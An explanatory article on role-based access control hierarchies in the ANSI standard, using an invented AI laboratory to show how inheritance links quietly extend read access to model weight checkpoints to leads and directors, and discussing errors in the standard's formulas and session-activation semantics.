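# Role hierarchies and how senior staff accumulate access to AI model weights

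## Roles, permissions and access to a checkpoint

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way of deciding who may do what on a computer system. Administrators attach permissions to roles, such as payroll clerk or database operator, and then place people in those roles instead of granting access to each person individually. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) traces the idea to the multi-user systems of the 1970s. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised it in 1992. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as the predominant model for advanced access control. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted a version as a national standard in 2004. A revision followed in 2012, and its publisher, the Information Technology Industry Council (2012), lists a 2022 reaffirmation of that revision as the current edition. The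 definitions below come from the original standard, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004).

Many RBAC systems also arrange roles in a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles beneath it. ANSI calls hierarchies "a natural means of structuring roles to reflect an organization's lines of authority". In most offices this is convenient and does little harm. For example, a manager who approves invoices can also open them. At a company that develops frontier AI models (the most capable of their time), the same arrangement can let research leads and directors copy the company's most valuable files without anyone deciding that they need to.

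### Weights and checkpoints

Those files contain the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its developer. According to the US research organisation RAND (2024), the holder otherwise needs only computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. Producing the weights is far harder. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

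A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save at intervals during training, so that a job that crashes can resume, and again when training ends. A checkpoint for resuming training holds more than weights, because the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) typically keeps two running statistics for every weight, and these account for most of the size, as *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) explains. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the whole checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion weights takes up 1,863 GiB, of which the weights, at four bytes each, are 621 GiB.

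Models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, so RAND advises security teams to assume that an attacker would copy no more than that. For the 166.7-billion-weight model, that is about 78 GiB, or one twenty-fourth of the full checkpoint, and would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

A single training run can also leave copies in several places. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, describes a system that wrote a full 923 GB checkpoint to the training machine's own drive, and a separate set of weights, about 225 GB, for serving and evaluation. Some saving methods hold another copy in the machine's main memory until the write finishes. Any of these copies is enough to run the model, so a rule about who may read "the checkpoint" has to cover all of them.

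A developer can change a stolen password but has no comparable remedy for stolen weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers cannot recall weights they have published on purpose. A hosting site can take its copy down, but people who have already downloaded the files can keep them, post them elsewhere and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer has no way to push a correction to their copies. Theft would have the same results. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary with stolen weights could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained model at scale.

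RAND counted one certain and one arguable case, up to 2024, of an irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak by someone who received a copy legitimately does not count as theft. The distinction matters little for designing access rules, since in both cases the file was open to someone who should not have been able to pass it on.

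The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about many kinds of attack, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated model weights. A company can give this kind of assurance only if it knows which staff could have read the files.

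### Users, roles and sessions

The ANSI standard for role-based access control (RBAC) defines a user as a human being, although the concept can extend to machines, networks and autonomous agents. An object is any resource that needs protection, such as a checkpoint file. An operation is something a program does to an object, such as reading or deleting it. A permission is approval to perform an operation on one or more objects, so reading a checkpoint and deleting it require separate permissions. A role is a job function with its associated authority and responsibility.

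Two relations connect these elements. The first is user assignment (UA), a set of pairs that each place a user in a role:

UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES

If Ines works on pretraining, the long first stage of training, UA contains the pair (Ines, Pretraining Engineer). The second relation is permission assignment (PA), which pairs permissions with roles:

PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES

One relation assigns users to roles, and the other assigns permissions to roles. Both are many-to-many, so a user can have several roles and a role can have several users, and the same holds for permissions. Ines can read the checkpoint because the first relation contains the pair (Ines, Pretraining Engineer) and the second contains (read checkpoint, Pretraining Engineer), though neither links her to the file directly. When she moves to another job, an administrator deletes the first pair and leaves the second alone. This suits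 the way organisations change. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations in which a role's permissions tended to change more slowly than its membership.

"Role-Based Access Control Models" proposes a test for whether a mechanism counts as a role. Finding out what its members may do should be about as easy as finding out who they are. Unix groups generally fail this test. Two system files list the members of every group, but an administrator who wants to know what a group can open may have to search the entire file system. A laboratory that relies on such groups could list everyone in its pretraining group and still not know which checkpoints they can read.

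Users exercise their permissions in sessions. A session belongs to one user, who switches on some or all of the roles open to them, a step known as activation. In the basic model, without a hierarchy, the permissions available in a session *s* are the union of those assigned to its active roles:

available permissions(*s*) = ⋃ assigned permissions(*r*), over every role *r* active in *s*

Suppose Ines also belongs to a Researcher role, which can query the model but cannot read its files. To test prompts, she can open a session with only the Researcher role active, and an attacker who takes over that session gets no permission to read the weights. Sandhu and colleagues describe this use of sessions, in which a member of a powerful role normally leaves it off and activates it when the work requires it. In their basic model, however, the user alone decides which roles to activate.

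Least privilege is the principle that people should hold only the permissions their tasks require. Role-based access control (RBAC) can support this principle but cannot enforce it, because a security officer can configure roles that violate it.

### Six kinds of access to a model

"Access to the model" can mean at least six things, and a laboratory that treats them as one permission will grant too much. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of access for people outside a company. It runs from using a chatbot, through sending requests by code and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), to downloading the weights. Staff need a similar scale, with additions for the people who run and guard the storage.

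The most important permission is raw weight access (W), which lets a user read the weight files. RAND recommends against giving even authorised users direct read access to any copy because it "enables trivial copying".

Much research involves using a checkpoint without reading its files, such as fine-tuning the model or running a battery of tests on it. Permission to submit jobs (J) is enough for this work, because a service loads the checkpoint, runs the job and returns the results. RAND sketches one such service for fine-tuning, which keeps the weights inside and offers two functions. One takes inputs in numerical form and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients (the corrections that training computes) for that layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

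The difference between J and W depends on what the service allows. If a function returns a single weight on request, a user can call it repeatedly to copy the whole model. An engineer can also copy the model through a service that runs it against any scoring formula the engineer supplies and returns the score. RAND also notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings), provide full access to the weights, so people who use these tools have W, whatever their permission is called.

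Querying the model (I, for inference) is narrower still: the user sends text and receives text. J and I together make up mediated use, in which a person works with the model through a service without access to its files. Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a group of outsiders had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation, in part because one of them was a contractor for the company. But mediated use ends when someone cuts off access, whereas a copied checkpoint keeps working. A patient attacker might be able to reconstruct or imitate a model from its answers. RAND includes both methods in its list of attacks, though its experts were very uncertain how feasible they are.

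The other three permissions belong to the people who look after the files. Administering storage (S) covers creating storage volumes and moving, replicating and deleting files. Controlling the decryption key (K) is a separate permission if the laboratory encrypts its checkpoints and keeps the keys in a dedicated management system, as RAND recommends. Neither permission is then enough to read a checkpoint, because S gives access only to the encrypted files and K only to the key. One person with both could obtain a readable copy without having been granted W.

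*Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* points out that PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, by default saves checkpoints in a format that can run hidden code when a program loads the file. An administrator who can replace a checkpoint could therefore plant code that runs with the permissions of the next person to open it.

The last item is reading the access logs (L), which record who has touched the checkpoint and when. RAND recommends logs that accept new entries but no edits. The people who check the logs should preferably not be those whose actions they record. Sandhu and colleagues describe this division of labour in older mainframe systems, where an operator could access every resource but not change permissions, a security officer could change permissions but not access any resources, and an auditor could read the audit trail.

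### An invented laboratory

The laboratory in the following table is invented, and its head counts are there only to make the arithmetic concrete. It has one frontier checkpoint and 118 staff with one role each, so UA contains 118 pairs. For simplicity, its job service keeps the weights from the people who submit jobs, and neither S nor K alone counts as permission to read the files.

| Role | Members | Inherits directly from | Permissions assigned directly |
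|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | none directly | – | none of the six |
| Researcher | 60 | Employee | I, J |
| Pretraining Engineer | 8 | Researcher | W |
| Research Lead | 6 | Pretraining Engineer | none |
| Infrastructure Engineer | 20 | Employee | S |
| Checkpoint Storage Operator | 4 | Infrastructure Engineer | W |
| Infrastructure Manager | 3 | Checkpoint Storage Operator | none |
| Security Analyst | 10 | Employee | L |
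| Key Custodian | 3 | Security Analyst | K |
| Security Manager | 2 | Key Custodian | none |
| Director | 2 | Research Lead, Infrastructure Manager, Security Manager | none |

The third column follows the management chart. Research, infrastructure and security each have three ranked roles, and the two directors rank above all of them. The Employee role is below all the others and provides the access all staff need, such as email, so nobody needs to be assigned to it directly.

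The laboratory gave W directly to only two roles, which together have twelve members. Pretraining engineers need it to restart failed training runs from saved checkpoints and to inspect the files when something looks wrong, and storage operators need it to verify that a copy at a second site opens correctly. The last column reads "none" for leads, managers and directors, but the column beside it connects some of these roles to W through one or more intermediate roles. An auditor who checked only the last column would count twelve people who can read the weights and miss anyone who has access only through those connections.

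## General and limited role hierarchies

In the invented laboratory, twelve people have raw weight access (W) directly, and the hierarchy extends it to eleven more: six research leads, three infrastructure managers and two directors. All 23 can read and copy the checkpoint. ANSI defines a general role hierarchy, in which a role may inherit directly from any number of other roles, and a limited role hierarchy, in which it may inherit directly from only one. The laboratory uses a general hierarchy, because its Director role inherits directly from three others.

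### Seniority as a partial order

ANSI treats a hierarchy as a relation between roles, called RH:

RH ⊆ ROLES × ROLES

The notation r₁ ≥ r₂ means that r₁ is senior to r₂ or is the same role. RH must be a partial order, meaning it is reflexive, transitive and antisymmetric.

A reflexive relation holds between every role and itself, so Researcher ≥ Researcher. Reflexivity lets a single formula cover both a role's own permissions and the ones it inherits.

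Seniority is transitive, so a role can inherit permissions from roles any number of levels below it. Because Research Lead ≥ Pretraining Engineer and Pretraining Engineer ≥ Researcher, Research Lead ≥ Researcher, even though no administrator linked those two roles directly.

Antisymmetry rules out loops, so two different roles cannot each be senior to the other. If Pretraining Engineer also inherited from Research Lead, both roles would have the same permissions and members, and one would be redundant.

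The order is partial because some roles are not ranked relative to each other. For example, Research Lead is neither above nor below Security Manager, so research leads gain no permissions from the security branch, such as control of the decryption key (K).

Administrators enter only the direct links, and software works out the rest of the order. *Integrating Logic Rules with Everything Else, Seamlessly* (2023), which uses role-based access control as a programming example, describes the calculation. The program starts with the links, adds every pair that transitivity implies (the result is called the transitive closure), and then pairs each role with itself. The laboratory's 12 links imply 16 further pairs, such as Director ≥ Researcher, and pairing each of the 11 roles with itself brings the total to 39.

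ANSI's command for creating a link, AddInheritance, takes the names of two existing roles. It fails if the link already exists or would create a loop. Otherwise it places the senior role, and every role above it, over the junior role and every role below it. Suppose the laboratory had entered all its links except the one between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer. Adding that link would place Research Lead and Director above Pretraining Engineer, Researcher and Employee, and the six leads would gain W. The administrator would have typed only the two role names, not the permission to read the checkpoint or the name of any lead.

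### Permissions pass up and membership passes down

The relations UA and PA record only what administrators assigned directly. To find out who can use a role once there is a hierarchy, ANSI distinguishes its assigned users, whom an administrator placed in the role itself, from its authorized users, who belong to the role or to any role senior to it:

authorized users(*r*) = { *u* ∈ USERS : (*u*, *r′*) ∈ UA for some role *r′* ≥ *r* }

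A similar formula gives the permissions of a role, including those it inherits:

authorized permissions(*r*) = { *p* ∈ PERMISSIONS : (*p*, *r′*) ∈ PA for some role *r′* with *r* ≥ *r′* }

Membership passes down the hierarchy, so the authorized users of Pretraining Engineer are the people assigned to that role or to any role above it. These are 8 engineers, 6 leads and 2 directors, or 16 people. Permissions pass up the hierarchy, so a role's authorized permissions include those of the roles below it. Pretraining Engineer has W of its own and inherits from Researcher the permissions to query the model (I) and to submit jobs (J).

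A link between two roles has both effects. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, the draft from which the standard developed, put them into one formula:

r₁ ≥ r₂ ⇒ authorized permissions(r₂) ⊆ authorized permissions(r₁) and authorized users(r₁) ⊆ authorized users(r₂)

The 2004 standard still describes both effects in words, but its formula includes only the one about permissions. The omission matters little because the definitions of authorized users and authorized permissions already imply both effects.

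Some organisations manage their hierarchy centrally and leave permissions to whoever runs each local system. For these cases, ANSI describes a link purely in terms of membership, so r₁ "contains" r₂ if everyone authorized for r₁ is also authorized for r₂. In a laboratory with several computing clusters, for example, a central administrator might place Research Lead above Pretraining Engineer. Every lead would then become a member of the engineers' role on each cluster and receive whatever permissions the local administrators had granted to it, even if the central administrator did not know what they were. In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino distinguish three readings of a link, which differ mainly in what a user can do during a session.

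### Who can read the checkpoint

The following table shows the results of the two formulas for every role in the laboratory. It also includes the permissions to administer storage (S) and read the access logs (L).

| Role | Assigned users | Authorized users | Authorized permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0 | 118 | none of the six |
| Researcher | 60 | 76 | I, J |
| Pretraining Engineer | 8 | 16 | I, J, W |
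| Research Lead | 6 | 8 | I, J, W |
| Infrastructure Engineer | 20 | 29 | S |
| Checkpoint Storage Operator | 4 | 9 | S, W |
| Infrastructure Manager | 3 | 5 | S, W |
| Security Analyst | 10 | 17 | L |
| Key Custodian | 3 | 7 | L, K |
| Security Manager | 2 | 4 | L, K |
| Director | 2 | 2 | I, J, W, S, L, K |

Two roles have W directly. Pretraining Engineer has 16 authorized users and Checkpoint Storage Operator has 9. The two directors are in both groups, so the total is 23 people, not 25. Nearly half of them can copy the weights only because of the hierarchy.

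The directors appear twice because they get W by two routes, research and infrastructure. If the laboratory removed the link between Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer, the six leads would lose W and the total would fall to 17, but the directors would still have W through the storage operators. An administrator would have to find and close both routes to take it away from them.

Even that would not be enough, because the directors also inherit S from the infrastructure branch and K from the security branch. Of the 118 staff, 29 hold S and 7 hold K, but only the two directors hold both. They could copy the encrypted checkpoint and decrypt it even if the laboratory withdrew W from every role. They also hold L, so they can read the logs that record their own access.

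ANSI calls this arrangement, in which a role inherits directly from two or more others, multiple inheritance. Director is the only role in the laboratory that uses it. The standard lists two advantages. Administrators can build a role from several smaller ones to match how the business works. They can also treat users and roles alike, drawing each user in the role diagram above the roles that user belongs to. The Director role is an extreme case of the first advantage, because it has all six permissions and inherits every one of them.

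A system can conform to the ANSI standard without letting an auditor query all this directly. A conforming product must be able to list the users assigned to a role and the roles assigned to a user. If it supports hierarchies, it must also be able to list authorized users and authorized roles. Listing the permissions of a role or a user is optional, because many widely accepted products could not do it when the standard was written. The standard has no query that takes a file and returns everyone who can read it. The auditor could merge the lists of authorized users for Pretraining Engineer and Checkpoint Storage Operator, but would first need to know that these are the roles with W. Alternatively, the auditor could use an optional query that returns what one user may do with one object, but would have to run it 118 times.

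### Why the standard includes hierarchies

In a non-binding annex that explains the design, ANSI gives two reasons for including hierarchies. The first is that they save work, since many people in an organisation need the same general permissions and assigning those permissions to each role separately would be "inefficient and administratively cumbersome". The second is that they support the organisation's structure. The annex calls hierarchies "arguably the single most desirable feature in addition to core RBAC".

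With the hierarchy, the laboratory's administrators made 19 entries, consisting of 7 permission assignments and 12 links. Without it, they would need 24 permission assignments to give every role the same access, so the hierarchy saves only five entries for the six permissions. It saves much more on permissions that everybody needs. If all staff need 20 ordinary permissions, for things like email and calendars, an administrator can assign them to Employee in 20 entries. Assigning them separately to the ten roles that have members would take 200.

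For W, the hierarchy saves three entries, one each for Research Lead, Infrastructure Manager and Director. If administrators had needed to make those entries by hand, someone would have had a chance to ask whether a director needs to read the weight files. ANSI's efficiency argument is good for email but weak for a permission that few people need, because most of the work saved there is deciding who should have it.

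The argument about organisational structure depends on what the links between roles represent. Li and colleagues give a medical example in which the senior roles Cardiologist and Dermatologist share the permissions of the junior role Doctor. This makes sense because a cardiologist is a doctor and does a doctor's work. They also describe a Project Manager role that combines the permissions of Programmer and Quality Assurer. A project manager is not necessarily a programmer, so this link rests on the assumption that people who supervise a task should be able to carry it out. The laboratory has both kinds of link. Its pretraining engineers also query the model and submit jobs, much as a cardiologist does general medical work, while its directors, like the project manager, supervise work they do not necessarily do themselves.

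Building a role hierarchy around the work people do takes more effort than copying the management chart. *RBAC Standard Rationale* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu, 2007), a reply to Li and colleagues, reports that the main difficulties users of the standard raise are in constructing roles and hierarchies, and that researchers and practitioners broadly agree the task is difficult and costly. A management chart already exists, which probably explains some of its appeal as a substitute.

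### Limited hierarchies

According to *RBAC Standard Rationale*, the earliest formal model, by Ferraiolo and Kuhn in 1992, represented the hierarchy as a tree, and later work, particularly by Sandhu and colleagues, replaced the tree with a partial order for greater flexibility. The ANSI standard includes limited hierarchies because a number of products supported only restricted structures, which were still a substantial improvement over no hierarchy.

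The rule for a limited hierarchy uses the idea of an immediate descendant. Role r₂ is an immediate descendant of r₁, written r₁ ≫ r₂, if r₁ is senior to r₂ and no other role lies between them. Researcher is an immediate descendant of Pretraining Engineer, but not of Research Lead. In a limited hierarchy, no role may have more than one:

*r* ≫ r₁ and *r* ≫ r₂ ⇒ r₁ = r₂

ANSI also redefines the AddInheritance command for this case. The command fails if the senior role already has a descendant.

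Ten of the laboratory's eleven roles already comply. Employee has no descendants and nine others have one each. Director has three, so the laboratory would have to remove two of its twelve links. The effect depends on which of Director's links it keeps.

| Director inherits directly from | Directors' permissions | People with W |
|---|---|---|
| All three branches (general hierarchy) | I, J, W, S, L, K | 23 |
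| Research Lead only | I, J, W | 23 |
| Infrastructure Manager only | S, W | 23 |
| Security Manager only | L, K | 21 |

If the directors keep the research or infrastructure branch, they retain one of their two routes to W, and the total stays at 23 people. If they keep the security branch, they lose both routes, which leaves 21 people: 8 pretraining engineers, 6 leads, 4 storage operators and 3 infrastructure managers. The rule doesn't affect the nine leads and managers, who keep W in every case because each inherits it within a single chain where every role has only one immediate descendant.

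The restriction does make a stolen copy harder to decrypt. In the general hierarchy, the directors hold both S and K. In all three limited versions nobody holds both, so decryption would take two people, unless the thief already had W. The restriction achieves this by preventing one role from combining several branches, but it doesn't stop a permission from rising through a branch.

The rule also does not limit how long a chain can be. Suppose the laboratory used a product with limited hierarchies but insisted that directors inherit all six permissions. It could stack the branches, with the infrastructure roles above the research roles and the security roles above those. Every role except Employee would then have exactly one immediate descendant, as the rule requires. The 58 people who are not among the 60 researchers would all hold W, more than doubling the number of people who can copy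 the weights.

A less drastic way around the rule is to assign people to several roles, since the rule restricts only links between roles and user assignment remains many-to-many. Ferraiolo and colleagues illustrate this with a small accounting department. John belongs to the Cashier Supervisor role, which also authorizes him for Cashier and Accounting. His assignment would fit a limited hierarchy even if the diagram showed him as a role. His colleague Frank has more than one role, so he would need more than one immediate descendant and could not be shown that way, but the standard still permits his assignments.

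The laboratory could do the same for its directors. If Director inherits only from Security Manager, an administrator can also assign both directors to Research Lead and Infrastructure Manager. This adds four pairs to UA, for a total of 122, and gives the directors all six permissions again. The number of people with W returns to 23, but the directors' access is easier to notice because an administrator had to assign it explicitly and they now appear by name among the assigned users of Research Lead.

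### Trees of the opposite shape

ANSI's main definition of a limited hierarchy allows each role only one immediate descendant but any number of immediate ascendants, the roles directly above it. A binding annex on the required functions is looser, describing a limited hierarchy as a tree or an inverted tree in which AddInheritance permits a single ascendant or a single descendant. A product could therefore limit each role's immediate ascendants instead of its descendants and still fit the annex's description.

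The names of these shapes vary between papers. Ferraiolo and colleagues use "tree" for the structure in which each role has one immediate descendant, and note that an inverted tree is also possible. Li and colleagues call the same structure an inverted tree. A buyer therefore has to find out whether a product restricts the number of immediate descendants or immediate ascendants a role can have.

If each role may have only one immediate ascendant, Director can inherit from all three branches, because it is the only role directly above each of them. Employee breaks the rule because it has three immediate ascendants: Researcher, Infrastructure Engineer and Security Analyst. The laboratory would have to disconnect Employee from two of them and assign the common permissions, such as email, to those two branches separately. With 20 such permissions, this would take 40 additional entries. The directors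 would keep all six checkpoint permissions, and 23 people would still hold W.

As Li and colleagues explain, a hierarchy in which each role has only one immediate descendant lets several senior roles share a junior role's permissions but does not let one role gather permissions from several others. The opposite structure is worse for protecting weights because it prevents sharing, which is harmless for permissions such as email access, and lets one senior role combine permissions, which is harmful.

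### Errors in the printed formulas

Li and colleagues found four errors in the standard's definitions of hierarchies, including one that reverses who gets access. Most readers could guess what the designers meant, but a standard is partly meant to make guessing unnecessary.

That error is in the formula for authorized permissions, where ANSI prints the condition as *r′* ≥ *r* when it should be *r* ≥ *r′*. As printed, the formula collects permissions from a role and those above it, instead of those below it. In the laboratory, Researcher would then gain W from Pretraining Engineer, and Infrastructure Engineer would gain it from Checkpoint Storage Operator. Going by each person's own role, 92 people would hold W, including all 60 researchers, while the leads, managers and directors would hold none of the six permissions. The formula also contradicts the definition of the hierarchy on the same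 page, where a senior role's permissions include those of its juniors.

The condition for a limited hierarchy is wrong in a different way. ANSI prints it with ≥ where it needs ≫:

*r* ≥ r₁ and *r* ≥ r₂ ⇒ r₁ = r₂

Li and colleagues point out that this condition allows at most two levels. If *r* is above r₁ and r₁ is above r₂, then *r* is senior to both, so r₁ and r₂ must be the same role. That would rule out the laboratory's four-level chain from Employee through Researcher and Pretraining Engineer to Research Lead. Taken literally, the condition even prevents any role from inheriting from another. Every role is senior or equal to itself, so r₁ can be *r*, and then any role that *r* inherits from must also be *r*. This error is unlikely to do much damage, because a developer who followed it would notice at once that the hierarchy did not work. ANSI's description of the AddInheritance command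 for limited hierarchies gives the correct rule.

Reflexivity also causes the problem in the definition of an immediate descendant. A role r₂ is an immediate descendant of r₁ only if no third role r₃ lies between them. ANSI requires r₁ to differ from r₂, and r₂ from r₃, but not r₁ from r₃. Pretraining Engineer itself then counts as a role between Pretraining Engineer and Researcher. The same is true of every other pair, so no role would have any immediate descendants. Li and colleagues correct the condition by replacing r₁ ≠ r₂ with r₁ ≠ r₃.

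The remaining error is in how ANSI introduces inheritance, stating that r₁ inherits r₂ if all privileges of r₂ are also privileges of r₁. This would make the hierarchy depend on which permissions roles happen to have. Research Lead and Pretraining Engineer both have I, J and W, so by this test each would inherit from the other, which antisymmetry forbids. Li and colleagues add that the hierarchy could then change whenever an administrator changed a permission. In a working system, administrators instead create the inheritance links, which determine the permissions each role inherits.

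Two of the optional queries have a further mistake. ANSI describes RolePermissions as returning all permissions that a role has directly or inherits, and RoleOperationsOnObject as returning everything a role may do with one object. Both printed formulas introduce a junior role *q* but then look up the permissions of the original role instead of those of *q*, so they return only the permissions that administrators assigned to the role directly. An auditor who queried the Director role in a product that followed these formulas would get an empty list. UserPermissions, the corresponding query for a person, has the correct formula and would return all six permissions for either director.

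Li and colleagues note that the standard's errors were also in the 2001 proposal. The errors remained after a public review at the end of that year and the debate before approval in 2004. Liu and Stoller, in *Role-Based Access Control*, also found errors in the standard and published a corrected and simplified specification, which includes hierarchies. Besides correcting formulas, Li and colleagues argued that a system should store the links administrators created, not only the resulting partial order, because the difference matters when someone deletes a link.

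Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu thanked Li and colleagues for pointing out technical errors but defended the partial order and most of their other choices. They said anyone could correct the errors by proposing an amendment, a process that typically takes a few months.

### Editions since 2004

The corrections took longer than that, if they were made at all. ANSI (2011), a related standard on implementing role-based systems, cites the 2004 text as reaffirmed in 2009, two years after the exchange over its errors. Meanwhile, *RBAC Standard Revision*, a notice from the time, reports that a task group including Microsoft, NIST and the Veterans Health Administration was considering a revision and expected to need six to twelve months. NIST dates the work on the update from 2007 to 2012.

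The revised edition appeared on 29 May 2012. ANSI describes it as having the same two main parts as the original, a reference model and a specification of functions, along with a companion standard for constraints that depend on conditions outside the system. Neither this description nor NIST's account of the revision mentions the formulas, so it is unclear whether the task group corrected them. ANSI lists no amendments or corrections to the 2012 text under either its 2017 reaffirmation or the current one.

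A laboratory choosing a product can settle this question with a test rather than from the text. It can create three test roles in a chain and give the middle one permission to read a harmless file. A member of the top role should then be able to open the file, and a member of the bottom role should not. An administrator can check whether the product allows multiple inheritance by trying to link the top role to a fourth role outside the chain.

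## What a senior role's member can use in a session

In the invented laboratory, 23 people have raw weight access (W), but they can use it only through the roles active in a session. Whether a research lead's session can read the checkpoint therefore depends on what it means for one role to inherit another. Li and colleagues found that the ANSI standard allows three readings: user inheritance, permission inheritance and activation inheritance.

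### Three readings of one link

Suppose Tomas, one of the six research leads, logs in, activates Research Lead and tries to open the checkpoint. That role has no permissions of its own, so whether he succeeds depends on the role's link to Pretraining Engineer, which has W.

Under user inheritance, everyone authorized for the senior role is also authorized for the junior one. The link makes Tomas a member of Pretraining Engineer but adds no permissions to the Research Lead role, so he can't open the file with Research Lead alone. To open it, he has to know that Pretraining Engineer exists and activate that role. If he also wants to query the model, he has to activate Researcher.

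Under permission inheritance, the Research Lead role itself acquires the permissions of the roles below it, so Tomas can open the file immediately. However, he is not a member of those lower roles and cannot activate them separately, so he cannot open a session that lets him query the model without also letting him read its weights.

Under activation inheritance, activating Research Lead also activates every role below it. The file opens because Pretraining Engineer is now active. Tomas sees no difference from permission inheritance, but the system lists four active roles instead of one. The list matters if the laboratory has separation-of-duty constraints, which forbid people to use certain roles together. Under permission inheritance, a session can gain a role's permissions without activating the role, so a system that checks only active roles will overlook them.

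| Reading | Active roles after Tomas activates Research Lead | Can he read the checkpoint? | Could he activate only Researcher instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User inheritance alone | Research Lead | Not until he activates Pretraining Engineer | Yes |
| Permission inheritance alone | Research Lead | Yes | No |
| Activation inheritance alone | Research Lead, Pretraining Engineer, Researcher, Employee | Yes | No |
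| User and permission inheritance | Research Lead | Yes | Yes |

The same 23 people can obtain W under every reading. Li and colleagues note that user and permission inheritance have the same effect in a system without sessions or constraints. With sessions, the readings differ in whether a lead must take an extra step to get W and whether he can choose to work without it.

Li and colleagues suggest always combining user and permission inheritance, and adding activation inheritance when a session can have several active roles. This is convenient, and it lets careful users activate a less powerful role. But Tomas would have to make that choice every time he logged in. If he activated the role that matches his job, he would have W.

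### What ANSI leaves to the implementer

A binding annex to the 2004 ANSI standard does not specify whether inherited roles activate automatically or the user must activate them. The standard requires only that a product that uses explicit activation give users a way to do it. Two conforming products can therefore differ in whether Tomas must activate his inherited roles himself.

The function that decides whether to allow a request, CheckAccess, adds a complication. It allows an operation if at least one active role has the necessary permission in PA, the relation that records direct assignments:

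access allowed(*s*, *p*) ⇔ (*p*, *r*) ∈ PA for some role *r* active in *s*

The part of the standard on hierarchies redefines the functions for creating a session and activating a role, but not CheckAccess. A product that follows the CheckAccess formula and does not activate inherited roles automatically will deny Tomas's request, because PA contains no permissions for Research Lead.

Li and colleagues inferred that the standard's functions use user and permission inheritance but not activation inheritance, because AddActiveRole, the function for activating a role, adds only the role the user names. The CheckAccess formula does not fit their inference about permissions, since it leaves out permissions that an active role inherits. This is probably an oversight, because senior roles acquire the permissions of their juniors under the standard. The literal formula is safer for protecting weights,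 though, because Tomas would have to activate Pretraining Engineer before he could read anything.

Products also differ in which roles they activate at login. ANSI describes a default set of active roles for each new session, and this set may include inherited roles. If the default set for leads contains Pretraining Engineer, Tomas has W as soon as he logs in, even under user inheritance alone.

A laboratory that has set up the three test roles to check the direction of inheritance can also use them to test how a product handles role activation. A member of the top role should try to open the harmless file straight after login, then with only the top role active, and again after activating the middle role.

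### Should the readings stay together?

In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu rejected Li and colleagues' analysis. They argued that interpreting hierarchies differently in different circumstances would complicate the model and probably confuse practitioners. The standard integrates user and permission inheritance, and they doubted that the two should be separated. They added that Li and colleagues had considered only one of several ways of separating them.

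They also said that Li and colleagues' critique was wrong to state that a user cannot activate the junior role directly under activation inheritance alone. The standard allows this, so they concluded that the rest of the discussion was moot.

This objection does not apply to what Li and colleagues wrote, because they were describing activation inheritance alone. The standard also includes user inheritance, which lets Tomas activate Pretraining Engineer directly.

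The argument about simplicity is better. An administrator should be able to tell from a role diagram what a lead can do, without checking which constraints the system enforces. But the standard does not achieve this either, because it leaves automatic activation to each product, so two laboratories could draw the same diagram and get different results when a lead logs in. With separate names for the readings, a buyer can at least ask a supplier which one its product uses.

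### One active role at a time

The two groups also disagreed about products that allow only one active role per session, though both appealed to least privilege. The ANSI standard excludes these products because it requires that users be able to exercise the permissions of several roles at once. Li and colleagues wanted the standard to accept such products, and named the Informix database and Security-Enhanced Linux as examples.

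Li and colleagues argued that limiting each session to one role makes it easier to review what a session can do, because a reviewer can examine each role separately. If users can combine roles, the reviewer has to consider every combination. Tomas is authorized for four roles, which makes 15 possible combinations. A director is authorized for all eleven, which makes 2,047, although many give the same permissions.

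They also argued that limiting users to one role at a time makes mistakes less dangerous. When users can combine roles, they can use each newly assigned role together with all their existing ones, unless an administrator forbids it. With one role at a time, an administrator has to create a role to combine permissions, and an overly powerful role is easier to notice than a risky combination of small ones.

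In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu predicted that if users could activate only one role at a time, administrators would create roles broad enough to cover entire jobs, or users would have to log on and off many times a day. They also warned that users might end up with a separate account for each role, which would make it harder to hold them accountable. If users can combine roles, administrators can make a small role for each task and users can activate only the ones they need.

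Part of their reply concerns systems that restrict each person to one role. Li and colleagues instead proposed letting a person belong to many roles but use only one at a time. The prediction about broad roles still applies, because a task that needs permissions from two roles would require a combined role. Neither side measured what administrators actually do.

Assuming permission inheritance, the limit would not change access to the weights in the laboratory as first described, because everyone has one assigned role and Research Lead already inherits W. Director is the kind of broad role that Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu predicted, and it is easy to spot, as Li and colleagues expected.

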